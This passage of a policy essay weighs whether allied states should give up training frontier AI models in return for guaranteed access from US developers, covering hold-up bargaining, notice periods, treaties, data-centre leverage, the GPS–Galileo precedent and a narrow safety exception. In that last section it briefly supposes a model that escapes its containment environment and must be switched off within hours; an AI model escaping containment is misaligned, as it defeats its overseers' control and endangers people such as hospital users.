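The earlier calculation helps show when a joint model would be useful as insurance. If it trailed the frontier by *j* months, it would save *g* − *j* for every month of a cut-off, as long as the partners kept it up to date. With *j* = 4 and *g* = 6, that is two a month, so after nine months it would have saved as much as a new copy of the supplier's weights. With *g* = 3, it would save nothing, because the free download would be better. A joint model is therefore mainly useful if the cut-off is long, the partners refuse to use Chinese models, or open-weight releases have largely stopped.

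Brookings takes a position in between, proposing that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share large training runs and computing, keep buying from American suppliers, and hold open-weight models in reserve. Most of the effort would go into AI for industry and critical infrastructure, where these countries have factories, operating data and customers who care which country's law applies. A credible program would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. That estimate covers energy, semiconductors and deployment as well as models, so a partnership that only trained models could cost much less.

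Leicht has the better argument for most states. A country without the money, chips or engineers to train frontier models gives up almost nothing by promising not to try, and API capacity with a tested fallback gives it far more capability than it could build itself.

The choice is harder for a group such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which together could plausibly train a useful model somewhat behind the leaders. If they promised not to train one, they would give up that joint project and the knowledge, income and influence over safety it might bring. They would have good reason to refuse API capacity alone and ask for weights, at least in escrow, with a new deposit at every release.

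## How a supplier can make its promise harder to break

An ally that gives up training in return for access must close its training program at the start, while the supplier delivers access year by year. If the supplier stops, the ally needs years to rebuild. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once one side has made a sacrifice that it cannot quickly undo, the other can demand better terms.

### A bargain in two steps

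The ally first decides whether to give up training. Then, perhaps years later, a dispute arises and the supplier decides whether to keep its word. Suppose the ally's restraint is worth 10 units a year to the supplier, which looks five years ahead. Cutting the ally off would bring the supplier a one-time gain of 20 units, perhaps through a trade concession.

If the ally could resume training at once, the supplier would lose five years of restraint, worth 50, so it would keep its promise. If the ally needs four years to rebuild, the supplier loses only the fifth year, worth 10, and gains by breaking its word. In general, the supplier keeps the promise when

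*v*(*T* − *k*) + *c* > *b*

Here *v* is the yearly value of the ally's restraint, *T* the number of years the supplier looks ahead, *k* the number of years the ally needs to rebuild, *c* any other cost of breaking the promise, and *b* the gain from breaking it. If the ally dismantles its training program, *k* rises and the supplier has less reason to keep its promise. An ally that foresees this may refuse a bargain that would have benefited both sides.

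A promise can be worth accepting even if the supplier might break it. If the ally would gain 30 from a kept promise and lose 40 from a broken one, it should accept if it thinks the chance of a breach is below three in seven, or about 43 percent. The supplier can lower that chance by raising *c*, lowering *b* or shortening *k*.

The supplier can also gain from a threat that it never carries out. Leicht observes that the Trump administration uses American leverage in one area to get its way in another, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade, and expects Washington eventually to use its say over frontier models in the same way. Newspapers reported a similar tactic in December 2025, saying that Washington had suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain because it was unhappy with the British position on trade issues, including food standards.

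Damage to the supplier's reputation should be part of *c*. At the G7 summit in June, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But allies kept seeking access after the June controls, so reputation alone looks like weak protection.

### Published criteria and notice periods

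The supplier state could publish the grounds on which it may restrict an ally's access and promise, say, 90 days' notice. Officials who broke this promise would contradict their own published rules, which would embarrass them and give opponents in Congress something to cite. If Washington kept the promise, the notice would help an ally whose fallback model is six months behind the frontier as much as a new copy of the weights would.

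The notice period has to bind the government, because a developer that has promised 90 days' notice cannot keep supplying a model after the Commerce Department orders it to stop. A government can also rewrite its own criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect the day it was published in November, with 60 days for public comment afterward. It requires a license for advanced chips going to five more countries, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting one other senior official.

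Singapore, one of the five, had already joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The US Commerce Department exempted chips going to companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements, so the new requirement falls mainly on Singaporean and other non-American firms.

Suing would not help much either. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual public comment requirements and route to court review, leaving mainly constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers.

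The November rule also formally rescinded the 2025 control on exporting closed weights, so Commerce can no longer start enforcing that control. It could still write a new rule or send another letter.

### A treaty or a statute

Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their strategy for dependent states, and point out that customers who lost Anthropic's models in June had no contractual remedy. A treaty would give the ally a claim against the government that issued the order. Breaking the treaty would violate international law, and the United States might face arbitration if the treaty provided for it.

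Presidents can still leave treaties. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without first asking Congress. A treaty that either side can leave with a year's notice in practice guarantees only that year, but this would still be far better than an order that takes effect immediately. Such a treaty would be difficult to get because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

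Congress could pass a law barring the Commerce Department from restricting a named ally's access without a published finding. A president could not repeal the law alone, but Congress tends to include national security waivers in such laws, and officials could look for another law that allows the restriction.

Britain has had both a private promise and a firmer legal arrangement with the United States on nuclear weapons. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the memorandum when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of the sharing. In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that is still in force.

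The legal form of the 1958 agreement presumably helped it last. But Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so it no longer depended entirely on American goodwill. An ally that promised never to train frontier models would be seeking a similar agreement with as little bargaining power as Britain had in 1946.

### Data centers on the ally's soil

Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies good terms for building data centers, including subsidized electricity, in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the companies broke the guarantee, the ally could cut off the power and leave them with expensive machines they could not run. If Washington ordered the companies to end the ally's access, they would lobby against the order.

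Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Losing power at ten such sites would cost their owners almost $2 billion a month. In a chip shortage, the companies could not easily replace the lost capacity elsewhere.

Judging by the same model, cheap power is a poor way to attract them. Under the model's main assumptions, electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue, or under $10 million a month for such a site. A one-year delay costs an American site more than $500 million over its life. An ally would do better to offer a fast grid connection and ask for the access guarantee in return.

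There are several ways this could fail:

- The company that loses the data center may not be the one that withdraws the model. If Washington orders Anthropic to stop, the ally's threat falls on whichever cloud company owns the building.
- The company would argue that it had no choice, so the power contract has to state that a foreign government's order is no excuse.
- Cutting the power might also shut down services that the ally's own banks and hospitals use.
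- Companies usually install the chips, by far the most expensive part, at the end of construction. Until then they have little to lose, and after three to six years the chips need replacing. The threat weakens if the company stops buying new ones.

A project approved in Britain today would typically start running around October 2029, so an ally relying on this method should keep its training program until the chips are in place.

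### Goods the supplier needs

Some allies make things that American AI companies cannot do without. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. If the US government cut off Dutch access to frontier AI, the Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping machines or servicing those already in use.

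China showed in 2025 that this kind of pressure can work. After it announced sweeping controls on rare earths that October, it reached a truce with the United States. Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls.

A US ally would find it harder to do the same, because it relies on Washington for defense and its own exporters would lose sales. ASML depends on American parts, including light sources from San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly. The damage would also reach Taiwan's chip factories before it reached the United States. Britain has no product that gives it the same leverage over American AI companies. Leicht recommends that middle powers negotiate jointly. Britain could then benefit from Dutch or Korean leverage, if those countries were willing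 to risk their own exports for British access.

### Several suppliers and a right to resume training

Buying from several developers lowers *b*, because cutting off one model puts less pressure on an ally that can switch to another. The developer that cuts off the ally also loses a customer. But having several suppliers gives an ally little protection against Washington, since all the leading developers outside China are American.

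If access stopped, a release clause would free the ally from its promise not to train, and the supplier would lose the restraint it had bargained for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause that lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The legal right to train models is worth little to a country that has lost the ability to train them. In the example above, the supplier gained from a breach because the ally needed four years to rebuild. If the ally had kept a research team, a power connection and experience with smaller models, it might need only two. The supplier would then lose three years of restraint, worth 30, which is more than the 20 it would gain. A useful agreement would therefore let the ally keep training models below an agreed limit. The supplier may see this as preparation for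 cheating, but inspections could reduce that worry.

The two sides could also exchange access for restraint in stages. The ally might pause large training runs for one year at a time and renew the pause only if its access had been uninterrupted that year. Neither side would then risk much at any one time.

A supplier could avoid triggering a release clause by reducing access gradually, with tighter limits or an older model, and denying that access had stopped. The trigger should therefore be measurable, for instance 30 days in any year without the newest generally available model or with less than 80 percent of the agreed tokens. The same trigger could release an escrowed copy of the weights, which the ally could use while it rebuilt. The ally would also need enough chips already, since the Commerce Department could refuse to license more.

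### What governments agreed in 2026

The G7 "trusted partners" scheme came closest to a promise of access. Representatives of several countries raised it with Lutnick on the sidelines of a dinner at the opening of the summit in Évian, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Three diplomatic sources confirmed that leaders had discussed it (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The partners could have been countries or companies, and would have used the models for cyber defense.

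Macron expected progress within weeks. But in the part of their joint statement that Stargardter describes, the leaders only asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The G7 has not publicly adopted the scheme, so it does not bind Washington or the developers.

The American export program has advanced further. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to offer packages covering everything from chips to software applications. The call received 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, Commerce named the first 33 groups. By then the administration had begun calling AI "Super Intelligence," or SI, and had renamed the program to match.

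*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu." Chosen packages get faster export reviews, priority in talks between governments and referrals for federal financing. A faster review doesn't oblige Commerce to grant a license or leave one in place, and the department described its support as "subject to applicable law," according to CyberScoop. Any binding promise would have to come from the contract between a foreign buyer and the companies.

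*It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the program as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. An access guarantee would be one way to do this, because a company cannot offer one on its own.

Pax Silica is broader and looser. In June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity under it. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group as the best available forum, but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States. In November, fewer countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, also part of Pax Silica. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes this declaration as a commitment to coordinate the protection of AI technologies and infrastructure. Britain,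 Japan, South Korea and Australia had signed by mid-November, according to 박's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026). The signatories plan to set up working groups.

Neither of these accounts mentions a promise of model access in return. Allies may therefore be committing the technology and supply chains that give them leverage without getting the access they most need that leverage to secure. They get closer cooperation and perhaps more goodwill, but those are hard to enforce.

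The two Gulf deals are more concrete. On July 10, the U.S. Department of Commerce made it easier to export AI chips, military items and some satellites to the Emirates (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*). On November 23, it announced a deal with Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, of which 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 to American-run data centers in Qatar. Qatar accepted security rules, and Commerce will monitor compliance.

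The announcement does not mention access to models. Still, there will be American machines in Qatar, which is the starting point for Leicht's proposal. If the chips use about as much power as those at OpenAI's site in Abilene, 200,000 of them would need over 400 megawatts and could earn American companies roughly $800 million a month.

Britain regained early testing in October, but the British and American governments have published no agreement that would prevent another request like September's. Trump had said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

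| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it bind the US government? | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 "trusted partners," June | Access to the strongest models | No, the G7 only discussed it | No |
| Pax Silica declaration, June | General cooperation on AI | No | No |
| Emirati export rule, July | Chips, military items and satellites | Yes, until Commerce changes the rule | No |
| Early testing for Britain, October | Models before release | No | No |
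| San Francisco Declaration, November | Protection of AI technology | No known promise of access | No |
| Export packages, November | Chips, models and applications | No duty to grant or keep a license | Only through later contracts |
| Qatar deal, November | Up to 300,000 chips | Commerce has agreed to authorize them, with security conditions | No |

The only commitments that bind Washington at all concern goods, mainly chips, perhaps because officials can count and license chips far more easily than they can define continued access to the best model.

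### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation shows how allies have responded to a similar dependence. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone with a receiver can use its civilian signal for free. For years the Pentagon deliberately degraded that signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 meters. In 1996 President Clinton announced a plan to end the practice within a decade, and in 1997 Congress wrote free, continuous civilian service into law. The practice ended in May 2000.

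European governments had a published policy, an American statute, a free service and, in most cases, a military alliance with the supplier, but they still decided to build their own system. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, arguing among other things that Europe should not depend on a system under foreign military control. In December 2001, US Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to NATO defense ministers to object that Galileo's signals could interfere with military ones, but the EU approved the project three months later.

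Distrust was only one motive for Galileo, which was also expected to bring contracts and skilled jobs. But the project suggests that even a promise written into law may not satisfy an ally that can afford an alternative. Galileo cost about €10 billion and began its first services in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the Commission proposed it.

Galileo may also have improved American behavior. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible, and in 2007 the United States announced that it would buy new GPS satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal. But before Galileo was proposed, Clinton had already announced that the degradation would end, so American companies that wanted better accuracy probably deserve much of the credit.

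Most phones now use both GPS and Galileo. When a fault stopped Galileo for almost a week in July 2019, receivers fell back on GPS and few people noticed. An ally would want the same protection from a second AI supplier.

Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but after the Brexit vote the EU shut it out of work on the encrypted service for governments. Britain considered building its own system and dropped the plan in 2020 because of the cost. A country that helps to build a joint frontier model should settle in advance what it keeps if it leaves.

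AI is a harder case than navigation because every request uses scarce chips and a developer can close a single account. With GPS, the United States can't easily exclude one ministry in London, and an extra user costs it nothing. Galileo was also still useful when it arrived late, because navigation had not changed much in the meantime, but a frontier model that took 18 years, or even two, would be obsolete by the time it was ready.

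### A narrow safety exception

A supplier has a good reason to refuse an absolute guarantee. If testers find that a model helps attackers break into hospital networks, or that it escapes its containment environment, someone has to be able to switch it off within hours. A 90-day notice period would keep the dangerous model running all that time. The ally should want an emergency exception too, since its own hospitals would be among the targets.

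A broad exception would make the guarantee worthless. World trade law lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States cited this exception to defend its 2018 steel tariffs, which also applied to allies. When a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the tariffs in 2022, the United States replied that the panel had no authority to review such decisions.

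A narrower clause would have to settle at least these points:

1. **Grounds.** A named official states in writing which model is dangerous and what it can do. Trade disputes and general concern about foreigners do not qualify.
2. **Evidence.** The ally's testers receive the evidence within 24 hours, under secrecy if necessary.
3. **Equal treatment.** The restriction applies to comparable American users as well.
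4. **Substitute.** The ally keeps the previous model, with the same capacity.
5. **Duration.** The suspension ends after 14 days unless the official renews it with new evidence. AISI and CAISI both review any renewal.
6. **Consequences.** After 30 days in a year, the release clause takes effect, whatever the reason for the suspension.

An equal-treatment clause would do the most to separate safety from leverage. A flaw in Fable 5's filters was as dangerous in the United States as in Britain, so a real safety measure would normally cover both. The June order, which applied only to foreigners, would have broken the clause, and so would restoring Mythos 5 to American organizations first. Washington could fairly reply that some risks are greater abroad, such as theft from a badly protected data center. The clause could allow an exception for such risks if officials identified the weak site and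 restored access once the ally had fixed it.

The time limits would have allowed for a repair in June, because one renewal would have covered the whole 19-day shutdown without triggering the release clause. A more serious fault might take longer to fix, and the ally would then be free to train again even though the supplier had acted in good faith. The supplier should accept that outcome, because the ally would still have lost its access.

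The exception also has to cover copies that the supplier cannot switch off. An ally that runs a model on its own premises could promise to stop using it once both countries' testers confirmed the danger. The supplier would have to trust the ally to keep that promise, much as the ally trusts the supplier to keep providing access.
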